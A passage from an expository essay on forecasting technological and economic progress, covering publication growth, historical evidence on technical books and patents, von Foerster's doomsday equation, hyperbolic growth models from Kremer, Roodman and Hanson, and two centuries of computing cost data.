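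Databases also grow because their owners add journals that already existed. Bornmann and Mutz cite Michels and Schmoch's analysis of the Web of Science, a large commercial database. The number of articles in it rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, but growth in science itself accounted for only 17 percentage points of that rise. Counting only this growth lengthens the doubling time from about 19 years to 35.

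Most of these curves also plot running totals, which are slow to show changes in yearly output. Price's journal curve, which Goodstein (1994) reprinted in *The Big Crunch*, counts every journal ever founded, and Bornmann and colleagues add up all publications to date. When yearly output grows at 5%, the total equals about 21 years of current output. If yearly output then stopped growing, the total would still grow by 4.8% in the next year and by 3.3% ten years later.

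### What a count of papers measures

Price described the number of papers as a rough index of activity. He gave every paper equal weight, which doesn't distort the index as long as the mix of good and bad papers stays the same. He also thought yearly output was proportional to the number of researchers, and his approximate calculations supported this.

Later evidence supports him. Bornmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière, who examined more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for co-authorship, they found that scientists had not become more productive, and in most disciplines individual output had fallen. The number of papers has therefore grown largely because the number of scientists has, and anyone who extrapolates that growth is predicting how many people will become scientists.

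The number of published papers can rise without any gain in knowledge, for example when authors split one result across several papers. It can also understate gains. Scientists published less during the Second World War, but some of them were doing secret research that may have led to later discoveries.

Price suspected that important work grew more slowly than the total. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, he estimated that science doubles every 20 years if one counts only very good work. He also proposed that about half of all papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. In a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 would write half of the papers and perhaps 70 to 80% of the important ones. If so, a hundredfold rise in the number of scientists produces only a tenfold rise in the number who write half of the papers. He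 also conjectured that a field's stature rises with the logarithm of its number of authors, in which case exponential growth in authors brings only linear growth in stature. These are rules of thumb rather than measurements, but they show how much a forecast can change when it is based on something closer to knowledge than the number of papers.

Technology can also improve faster than the literature about it grows. The computer scientist Jim Gray reported that the number of computing research papers was doubling every five years, while the price-performance of computers had doubled every year since 1985 (Gray 1999, in *What Next?*). At those rates, ten years would bring four times as many papers and about a thousand times as much computing per dollar.

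### Technical books and the growth of cities

To find out whether writing carried useful knowledge, economists have compared places and industries with and without access to it. Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, did this with library records of 5.5 million books from ten European countries between 1450 and 1800. He compared each city with itself at other times, rather than with other cities as Dittmar's study of early presses had, which removes the effect of permanent advantages such as a good harbour. He estimates that a city that produced more books per head than three-quarters of printing cities grew about 19% larger over a century than it would have if it had produced no books.

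Books on technology and finance had the strongest association with growth, about twice as strong as books on medicine and history. Religion and literature, which made up most of the sample, had no reliable association. Science as a whole had none either, although chemistry and geology did. Queiró connects the chemistry and geology results to the chemical industry and coal mining. These results are only suggestive, because he tested 12 scientific fields and had subject codes for 12% of titles.

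Queiró also found no effect for business books, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. It therefore does not necessarily contradict Dittmar and Seabold's finding that business education books predicted growth before 1600.

The timing is a more serious puzzle. Queiró found that books predicted city growth from 1500 to 1750, but not in the second half of the eighteenth century, when the number of technical books rose fastest. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, found nearly the opposite in France. They measured the number of educated, technically curious people in each city by counting subscribers to one edition of the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work that described crafts and machines in detail. That edition had about 7,000 subscribers in France. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster after 1750, but not before. Literacy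 was higher in richer cities but did not predict which cities would grow. In a survey of French firms from the 1840s, firms in industries that used innovative technology tended to be more productive where there had been more subscribers.

The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Queiró counted books by where they were printed, and Paris produced 74% of French books. Squicciarini and Voigtländer counted subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* by where they lived, which is better for studying who used the knowledge. But subscribing was a sign of wealth and curiosity, so the subscribers might have promoted industry even without reading it. Squicciarini and Voigtländer's study is therefore good evidence that knowledgeable people mattered, but weaker evidence that the text itself had an effect.

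### Translating the industrial revolution into Japanese

Japan is a sharper test because its supply of technical books changed so suddenly. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages for technical books. In 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japan was in much the same position as other countries outside Europe, but by 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French. The number of technical books in Japanese doubled about every eight years between 1870 and 1900, compared with every 44 years over the previous two and a half centuries.

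The Japanese government did most of the translation of technical books into Japanese. Of the people known to have translated such books between 1870 and 1885, 74% were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that rivals could paraphrase. Japanese at first lacked words for things like the telegraph, and each translator might have invented their own. Officials gave translators a shared vocabulary by producing English–Japanese dictionaries in 1862 and 1871. The number of new words entering Japanese rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

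Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japanese exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend, but reached around 60% by 1896. To test whether books contributed to the rise, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry stood to gain from British technology by comparing the wording of its English manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals shared far more vocabulary with the patents than charcoal manuals did. The measure doesn't depend on what the Japanese chose to translate, so it can't simply reflect translators' interest in industries that were already growing.

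Between 1880 and 1910, industries one standard deviation higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster. Over 30 years, that extra productivity growth makes an industry about 43% more productive, which is a large gain but far smaller than one would infer from the export figures.

The pattern appeared in Japan only after the technical books did. Until 1890, Japan's trade, like that of the rest of Asia, was moving away from industries that relied on British technology. The pattern was weaker in regions that spoke one of the four main European languages and, on average, absent in other regions. This makes it hard to argue that these industries were simply growing quickly everywhere.

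However, Japan made other changes in the same period. It made elementary school compulsory in 1872, opened an engineering college with a Scottish head, and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. People educated in the 1870s were entering the workforce just as exports took off, and they too would have helped the industries that used British machinery most. Comparing industries therefore does not fully separate the effect of the books from the effect of the people who could use them. Juhász and colleagues describe access to technical writing as necessary but not sufficient.

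### Patent libraries in the United States

*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) isolated the effect of access to documents more cleanly. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to read patents usually had to visit a library that kept a collection. The US patent office added many such libraries between 1975 and 1997. Since patents were already in force nationwide, a new library changed only how easily people nearby could read them. After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20% compared with similar regions. Local inventors also cited patents from farther away and from a wider range of technologies. This advantage disappeared once people could read patents online.

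This is probably the most convincing evidence that technical documents themselves have an effect, and the effect is much smaller than in Japan. That makes sense, because American inventors already had schools, engineers, other books and a common language. Patents also measure inventive activity rather than useful results, so the study doesn't show that the regions became 8 to 20% better at solving problems.

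### What readers needed

In each of these cases, the effect of technical writing depended on who could read it and what they could do with it. Language alone could delay a project for years. In the 1850s, a Japanese lord showed his adviser an English book that turned out to be about cotton spinning. The adviser could not read English, so a translator spent a year translating the book into Dutch. The lord then planned a cotton mill, but it did not open until 1867, eleven years after he hired the adviser.

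Readers also needed schooling. By 1890, 91% of Japanese boys and 72% of girls were enrolled in elementary school, and the curriculum gave at least 40% of class time to scientific subjects. Some skills, such as the hand movements of an experienced spinner, could not be learned from text, so Japan paid for foreign instructors. Someone also had to apply the knowledge. Juhász and colleagues cite research showing that Japanese cotton mills with a college-educated engineer used different methods and were more productive than mills without one.

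A forecaster who expects more information to bring more progress has to ask what is scarce. Japanese manufacturers in 1870 lacked books they could read, so translations removed an obstacle. An inventor today who can already search millions of papers gains less from another million.

### Growing effort behind steady progress

The volume of scientific writing can grow while progress stays steady, because research may be getting harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some outcome by the number of researchers working on it, which it estimated from research spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. Research productivity had therefore fallen by about 5% a year, halving every 13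 years. Sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The table shows how a smooth curve can hide this. It assumes that some output, such as crop yield or chip performance, starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year, and that research productivity halves every 13 years while this growth continues. The last two columns show what happens if research effort stops growing in year 0. One column assumes that research gets harder simply as time passes, and the other that it gets harder only as researchers make progress.

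| Year | Effort needed for 2% growth | Output with that effort | Output with constant effort, harder over time | Output with constant effort, harder with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 26 | 4 | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 39 | 8 | 2.18 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 52 | 16 | 2.83 | 1.42 | 1.65 |

The 2% growth in the third column is not a stable feature of the technology, because sustaining it has taken a sixteenfold increase in effort. The two explanations for falling productivity give almost the same result over the first 13 years and differ much more after 50, so a short pause in funding would not distinguish between them.

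These numbers also help explain how the literature can grow rapidly while economic growth stays steady. World publications have doubled about every 14 years since 1952. If their number roughly tracks the number of researchers, research effort has been doubling about as fast as research productivity has been halving, and the two trends nearly cancel out. This is a loose comparison because it uses world publications but American research productivity. Still, it shows why a forecaster should not infer accelerating progress from a rising count of papers.

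Some economists question whether research is becoming less productive. Bloom and colleagues judge research productivity by whether a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage improvement. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts instead, so researchers may be contributing as much as ever even though each gain is a smaller percentage of a growing total. This disagreement matters less for forecasting than for judging researchers. Anyone who predicts a constant percentage growth rate still has to explain where the extra effort will come from, whether more people, more money or AI systems that do research. A forecast that extends the past trend will be too low if effort grows faster than it did before and too high if effort levels off.

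### Have papers become less disruptive?

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) looked for a decline in the content of research. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later authors cited them. A paper's score moves towards 1 when later authors cite it but none of the works in its reference list, which suggests that it replaced those works. The score moves towards −1 when they cite it together with those works, which suggests that it built on them. The average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010.

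An important paper can have a low score. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores below zero, although it became one of the most widely used works in physics and chemistry. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, by contrast, scores well above zero.

Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that missing data caused most of the decline. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because later authors can't cite anything in an empty list. The databases failed to record the references of many older papers. Suppose 30% of papers in 1945 have no recorded references, compared with 2% in 2010, and every other paper scores 0. The average then falls from 0.30 to 0.02, a drop of 93%, even though science hasn't changed. Reference lists have also grown longer,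 so later authors are more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after they exclude papers without references, even in the data their critics preferred. Both sides can be right, since a real decline may be much smaller than the original charts implied. A forecaster should put little weight on the 90% figure. The dispute does not affect Bloom and colleagues' estimates, which do not depend on citations. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year had stayed roughly constant. If that is correct, the scientific workforce is producing about as many of them as it did in 1945, when it was far smaller.

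## Industrialisation and the long-run growth of population and output

Books and papers are inputs to progress, and they can multiply while progress stays steady. Some forecasters have therefore looked at the results of progress instead, namely how many people the world supported and how much they produced. Estimates of world population go back as far as a million years, though the early ones are little better than guesses. Growth sped up over most of the record. Several writers have fitted hyperbolic curves that reach infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century, but the date predicted by the best known of these curves has already passed.

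### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began with the usual model of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, which produces a logistic curve. People, however, can communicate and cooperate. The paper treats humanity as a single team playing against nature and assumes that a bigger team plays better, so the growth rate rises with the population N:

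growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. The equation is then dN/dt = aN², and its solution, N = 1/(a(T − t)), becomes infinite when the year t reaches T.

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

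The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%, and the margin of error on the final date was 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Starting in 1960, the first doubling would take about 34 years and the next about 17. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

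The fit is less impressive than two thousand years of data might suggest. The paper's chart uses a logarithmic scale for the years remaining until doomsday, so the first thousand years take up only slightly more width than the period from 1900 to 1958. The paper also calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, although neither had the population figures, which scholars pieced together much later. The formula also fails when run backwards. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, as the paper itself points out.

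### Why it worked until the 1990s

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.12 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 | 12 |

For three decades the formula underestimated the world's population, which grew even faster than predicted because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates in many countries while birth rates stayed high. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still slightly above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. After that, the formula's predictions rose far above the actual population.

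The growth rate diverged from the formula much earlier than the population total did. In the formula, annual growth equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, as the researcher David Roodman points out in a 2020 post for the foundation Open Philanthropy. By 1980, the formula implied growth equal to the 1968 peak, but actual growth was already declining. The population total still seemed to fit the formula in 1990 only because growth in the 1960s had exceeded the formula's rate, and the later shortfall had not yet cancelled out that excess. Tests of this kind of forecast should therefore check the growth rate as well as the level.

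Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. In 1960, women had five children on average and there were 32 births a year per thousand people, according to the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*. Those figures are now 2.2 and 16. The population took 121 years to grow from one billion to two, and 48 years to reach four billion in 1974. It took another 48 years to reach eight billion, so the doubling time had stopped shrinking. The population may never double again, because current projections have it peaking at about 10.3 billion late this century.

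### What the authors meant

Only some readers, if anyone, took the exact day seriously. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described von Foerster as the latest person to foretell human extinction, and said he did it with "earnest and scholarly equations". He had trained as a magician, and he never publicly admitted to joking. According to the historian Alan MacEachern in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a letter about the paper before learning that the letter was itself a joke.

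The paper had a serious aim. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and said this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. It mentioned laws and heavy taxes as possible means. When a Nova Scotia woman wrote to von Foerster about forced pregnancies and poor birth control, he replied that he agreed with everything she said. MacEachern finds this exchange revealing but does not think it settles what the paper was meant to do.

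In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) recalls von Foerster telling him that he wanted to show how hopeless it is to apply a fixed model to a system that adapts, and to urge people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to. Rocha is relying on his memory of old conversations with a mentor, but his account fits the subtitle of von Foerster's paper, in which the prediction holds only if the population keeps growing as it has.

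Reporters and scientists marked the date with jokes. Hart, whom the BBC had asked for comment the day before, congratulated humanity on surviving. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, published in Newsweek, Alice Gibbs (2026) quoted the population biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was too wide to support an exact date. Cohen's more substantial criticism was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, DeGeurin (2026) reported that many governments were worrying about too few births and that the world's population was around 8.3 billion. Von Foerster's formula gives that population for 2004.

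Cohen's criticism is fair to the equation but less fair to the paper, which named halving the birth rate as the solution. The world's birth rate then fell by almost exactly half, mostly without the compulsion the authors had in mind.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues said that larger populations cooperate better, but they did not explain how this speeds up growth. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Inventing an idea takes no more work when more people use it, so if each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, a larger population improves its technology faster. Better farming then feeds more people from the same land. While most people live close to subsistence, the extra food lets more children survive rather than raising incomes, and the larger population has more ideas.

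This argument implies the doomsday equation. Let A be the level of technology and P the population. If everyone is equally inventive, A grows at a percentage rate proportional to P. With land fixed and incomes stuck at subsistence, P rises as a power of A, so P also grows at a percentage rate proportional to P. This is the doomsday equation with k = 1, close to von Foerster's fitted value of 0.99.

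Kremer checked the idea against population estimates going back a million years and against geography. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If bigger populations invent more, the largest region should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This comparison does not depend on the doubtful million-year population series, but it has only five cases, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

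The feedback loop between population and output broke when families began having fewer children as countries grew richer, so that higher output raised incomes instead of population. Kremer allowed for this by letting population growth rise with income at first and then fall. The Slate Star Codex post *1960* dates the break to around 1960, the year of von Foerster's paper. Until then, it argues, the economy had followed a trend towards infinite growth in the early twenty-first century so steadily that an ancient Egyptian economist could have predicted the date. That prediction would have required modern estimates of ancient output.

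The other links still work to some extent. A rich society can turn output into more researchers and better equipment even if its population is constant, although research has been getting harder. AI matters to this argument because machines that did research would restore the feedback loop, since more output would buy more machines, which would produce more ideas.

### Roodman's model of world output

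Roodman modelled the value of annual global output, which he thinks is a better guide than population to the world's capacity for innovation. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, calculated by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

In the simple version of his model, output y grows at the rate

g = s × y^B,

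where s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Kremer's loop has B = 1, while Roodman's estimate is about 0.55. He then added random shocks, such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward. An early breakthrough makes the economy larger, which makes the next breakthrough come sooner.

Adding randomness did little to make infinity avoidable, though he had hoped it would. Among simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, half explode by 1527, and some before 3000 BCE. When he started from 2019 instead, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability of no explosion was about 1 in 10^69. He calculated that probability as if the model were right, so it doesn't account for the far larger chance that the model is wrong.

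Roodman tested this by fitting the model to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the model had already been fitted to the earlier surge. All four results since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so these clusters suggest that the industrial revolution broke with earlier growth and that the recent slowdown is also more than chance.

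World output has grown more slowly since 2019 than Roodman's model implies. His fitted line rises by 54% between 2019 and 2025, while the world economy grew by roughly 20%, according to the International Monetary Fund's growth figures. The pandemic accounts for part of the gap, but growth was already well below the fitted rate before it began. The line has output growing by 6.4% a year in 2019, while actual output had taken 19 years to double, a rate of about 3.7% a year.

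Roodman concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, so it might explode or collapse, and that forecasters should keep a wide range of futures in mind. He does not treat 2047 as a prediction, and the model supports his conclusion better than it supports that date.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson described much the same history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted world product over two million years with three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy tends towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

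Output grew about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If another growth mode brings a similar speedup, output will double every 9 to 16 days. World product grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and Hanson used this pattern to estimate when the next might begin. He cautiously suggested that it could start within a century.

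The timing depends on what "a few hundred" means and on when industry began. Between 1820 and 2019, output grew about a hundredfold in Roodman's series. If the industrial mode started in 1820 and ends after a 300-fold rise, it has about 30 years left from 2019 at recent growth rates. A 600-fold rise would take 19 years longer. Hanson has only two past transitions for estimating the size of the next jump, so his range of 9 to 16 days is not an error range. His industrial mode, like Roodman's curve, also overstates recent growth, because output has recently taken 19 years to double rather than 6.3.

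Roodman objects that adding exponentials together has little basis in theory. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy already existed in miniature at least 12,000 years ago and grew unnoticed until it was large enough to matter. The economy of every future revolution would likewise already exist and be growing unnoticed. Hanson's modes are more useful as a description of past accelerations than as an explanation of them.

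### A smooth acceleration or a single break

Both Roodman and Hanson depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines where those estimates came from. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from a slow-growing farming economy to a fast-growing industrial one fits the evidence at least as well.

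A forecaster who believes in a smooth hyperbolic trend should expect further acceleration, because acceleration is part of that trend. If growth instead sped up in a single break, the past trend is not a reason to expect more acceleration. Another break could still come, but the forecaster would need other evidence to predict it.

In an exchange with Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, showed how much the evidence for early acceleration depends on the population estimate for year 1. If the population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold rise over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates, from 4 million to perhaps 200 million, give only about a 50-fold rise, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for year 1 is too low and the population only doubled between then and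 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, and most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 disappears. Christiano agreed that the estimate for year 1 could easily be wrong by that much.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. In several regions, these counts surge at about the time intensive farming began, which looks more like a series of steps than a smooth curve. But settled farmers also leave different kinds of remains, so the rise may partly reflect a change in how people lived rather than population growth. Garfinkel put the chance that these data are useless for deciding the question at about a third.

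Christiano's other argument is that one hyperbolic curve is simpler than three exponentials. The exponentials have more adjustable numbers, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Garfinkel answered that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much in energy, education and institutions that one equation covering them all would be surprising. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems about right, and such a fit is weak support for predicting a date.

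Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of the exponent B. Garfinkel's "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" was that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, or B = 1. But any value above 0 also leads to infinity at a finite date, so disproving B = 1 does not disprove a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the point. His own regression on population before 1700 gave a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 but includes 0, which would mean exponential growth.

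The predicted date still depends heavily on B. In the model without shocks, output becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. At the 3.7% rate of 2000–2019, that is about 27 years if B is 1, 50 years if it is 0.55, and 270 years if it is 0.1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which implies a B near 1. Roodman's estimate is about half that, and the early data are also consistent with zero.

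### Nordhaus's search for a singularity in recent data

Modern economies keep much better records, so the economist William Nordhaus studied them instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether decades of rapid improvement in computing were starting to accelerate growth in the whole economy. Computing can only raise overall growth by much if it becomes a large part of the economy.

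This might happen through changes in what people buy. Suppose that information goods make up 5% of spending and that their price falls tenfold relative to everything else. If buyers readily switch to them, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, their share rises to about 14%. If buyers switch less readily, with an elasticity of 0.8, the share falls to about 3%, as more of people's spending goes to things like housing and nursing that have not become cheaper. The fastest-improving sector then contributes less and less to overall growth. Nordhaus found that American spending looked more like the second case.

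Growth might also accelerate through production. If computers and other capital can readily replace workers, firms use more and more capital as it gets cheaper, until output depends almost entirely on machines that the economy can produce for itself. Growth then accelerates. Capital's share of income should rise in this case, and productivity growth should speed up. If production requires both machines and workers, the shortage of workers holds growth back.

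Most of Nordhaus's tests for a singularity were negative, and productivity growth in particular was not accelerating. Two indicators did move toward a singularity: capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were both rising. But they were rising so slowly that he projected a singularity to be about a century or more away.

These tests improve on extrapolating a trend because they measure the mechanism that would have to produce the acceleration, but they describe how well past computers could replace workers. A machine that could do most jobs would change that elasticity, and no trend in the earlier data would have predicted the change. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to a singularity, but weaker evidence about AI. They may also be too early to detect a change already under way.

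### The delayed gains from steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Nicholas Crafts, 2004) estimates steam's contribution to annual growth in British output per worker. The contribution was at most about 0.02 percentage points until 1830, rose to about 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850, and peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, about a century after the patent. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water wheels were often cheaper. Steam became important to the whole economy only after high-pressure engines cut the cost of steam power and railways and steamships put it to new uses.

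Electricity took about forty years to substantially raise productivity in American factories. Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity. Thomas Edison's company opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied more than half by about 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

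Factory owners at first used the new electric motors in old buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. These factories had several storeys so that every machine could be near a shaft. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but left everything else as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would abandon a working factory to do this, and architects and engineers had to learn the new designs.

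Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the increase. This is a correlation across industries, and firms that bought motors may also have been better run, but the timing fits his explanation well.

Because of these delays, to predict a machine's effect on output, forecasters have to estimate when it will exist and then add time for people to reorganise work around it. The delays also mean that the output series they extend does not yet include the effects of recent inventions. Someone who fitted a curve to British output in 1830 would have seen almost no sign of steam, sixty years after Watt's patent, and Nordhaus's productivity test would have been negative for electricity in 1900.

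Any trend in the delays depends on which invention each delay is measured from. The delay was about a century for steam, forty years for electricity and less for computers, but measuring from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which was pumping water out of mines by 1712, would add more than fifty years to the delay for steam.

A delay before output affects growth also prevents a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Suppose that an economy grows by 2% a year now and that its growth rate is proportional to its output, as in Kremer's loop. Its output becomes infinite in year 50. If its growth rate depends instead on output 20 years earlier, with the same past and the same 2% today, output in year 50 is only about 5.5 times today's. Output stays finite because growth over any 20-year period depends on output that was already finite at the start of that period. Growth still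 accelerates, and by year 80 output is about 350 times today's level.

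## Computing: two centuries of cost and speed data

A new machine can take decades to affect national output, so most forecasters of AI rely on records of the machines' cost and speed. For computing, these records go back to clerks with pencil and paper. Computing has improved enormously since then by any measure, but the estimated rate of improvement in any given period depends heavily on what researchers counted and how they priced it.

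### The price of a calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their computing power relative to a person calculating by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus used different tests for different eras. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time a device took to add. For machines from the next few decades, he used formulas that also accounted for features such as memory, and for recent machines he used sets of real programs, including chess, data compression and fluid dynamics. Errors can build up when several tests are joined into one series, so a colleague checked the result by having a Dell computer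 do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Its arithmetic was 470 billion times as fast as a person's, compared with 410 billion in the joined series, which is very close for a series that covers twelve powers of ten.

Nordhaus then converted each purchase price into a cost of use. For every machine, he assumed 10% real interest, 10% depreciation a year, and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus running costs. Running it day and night would produce more than four times as many calculations for the same capital cost, but this would be a one-time gain.

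To remove inflation, he divided by the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything an economy produces. On this basis, a calculation became about 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Measured in hours of work, it became 73 trillion times cheaper, because real wages rose about tenfold. The wage figure is the better one for forecasting when a machine will undercut a worker. Using it adds only about 1.5 percentage points a year to the trend, but this compounds to a tenfold difference over 156 years.

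The series leaves out software, programming languages and networks. It also does not count the ability to do tasks that older machines could not do, so Nordhaus thinks it probably understates progress. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test. Over the same eleven months, the same 30 personal computers improved by 27% a year on one test and 46% on another, and he could not find out why.

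The figures from before 1945 are much weaker. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for a single machine could differ by a factor of three. Results also depended on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. At the champion's speed, the abacus was about four and a half times as fast as hand calculation, but users with the lowest Japanese abacus licence were only about 10% faster.

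### The break around the Second World War

The table converts Nordhaus's growth rates for computing per dollar into doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time | Improvement in ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear trend | – |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
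| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 440-fold |

A statistical test put the most likely structural break at 1944, although it could not rule out neighbouring years. Before the war, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the typical cost of a calculation had fallen about fivefold since calculations were done by hand. Errors in the early data could change that fivefold figure considerably, but not enough to hide a break this large.

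Fitting a single exponential to the data from 1850 to 2006 gives a doubling time of about 3.6 years. Actual growth was much slower than that before World War II and faster in every decade after it. A fit that starts in 1945 is better, but the doubling time still varied more than threefold between decades. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before 1985, so a forecaster in 1985 would have had little reason to expect that the next decade would be the fastest on record.

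### Six record series

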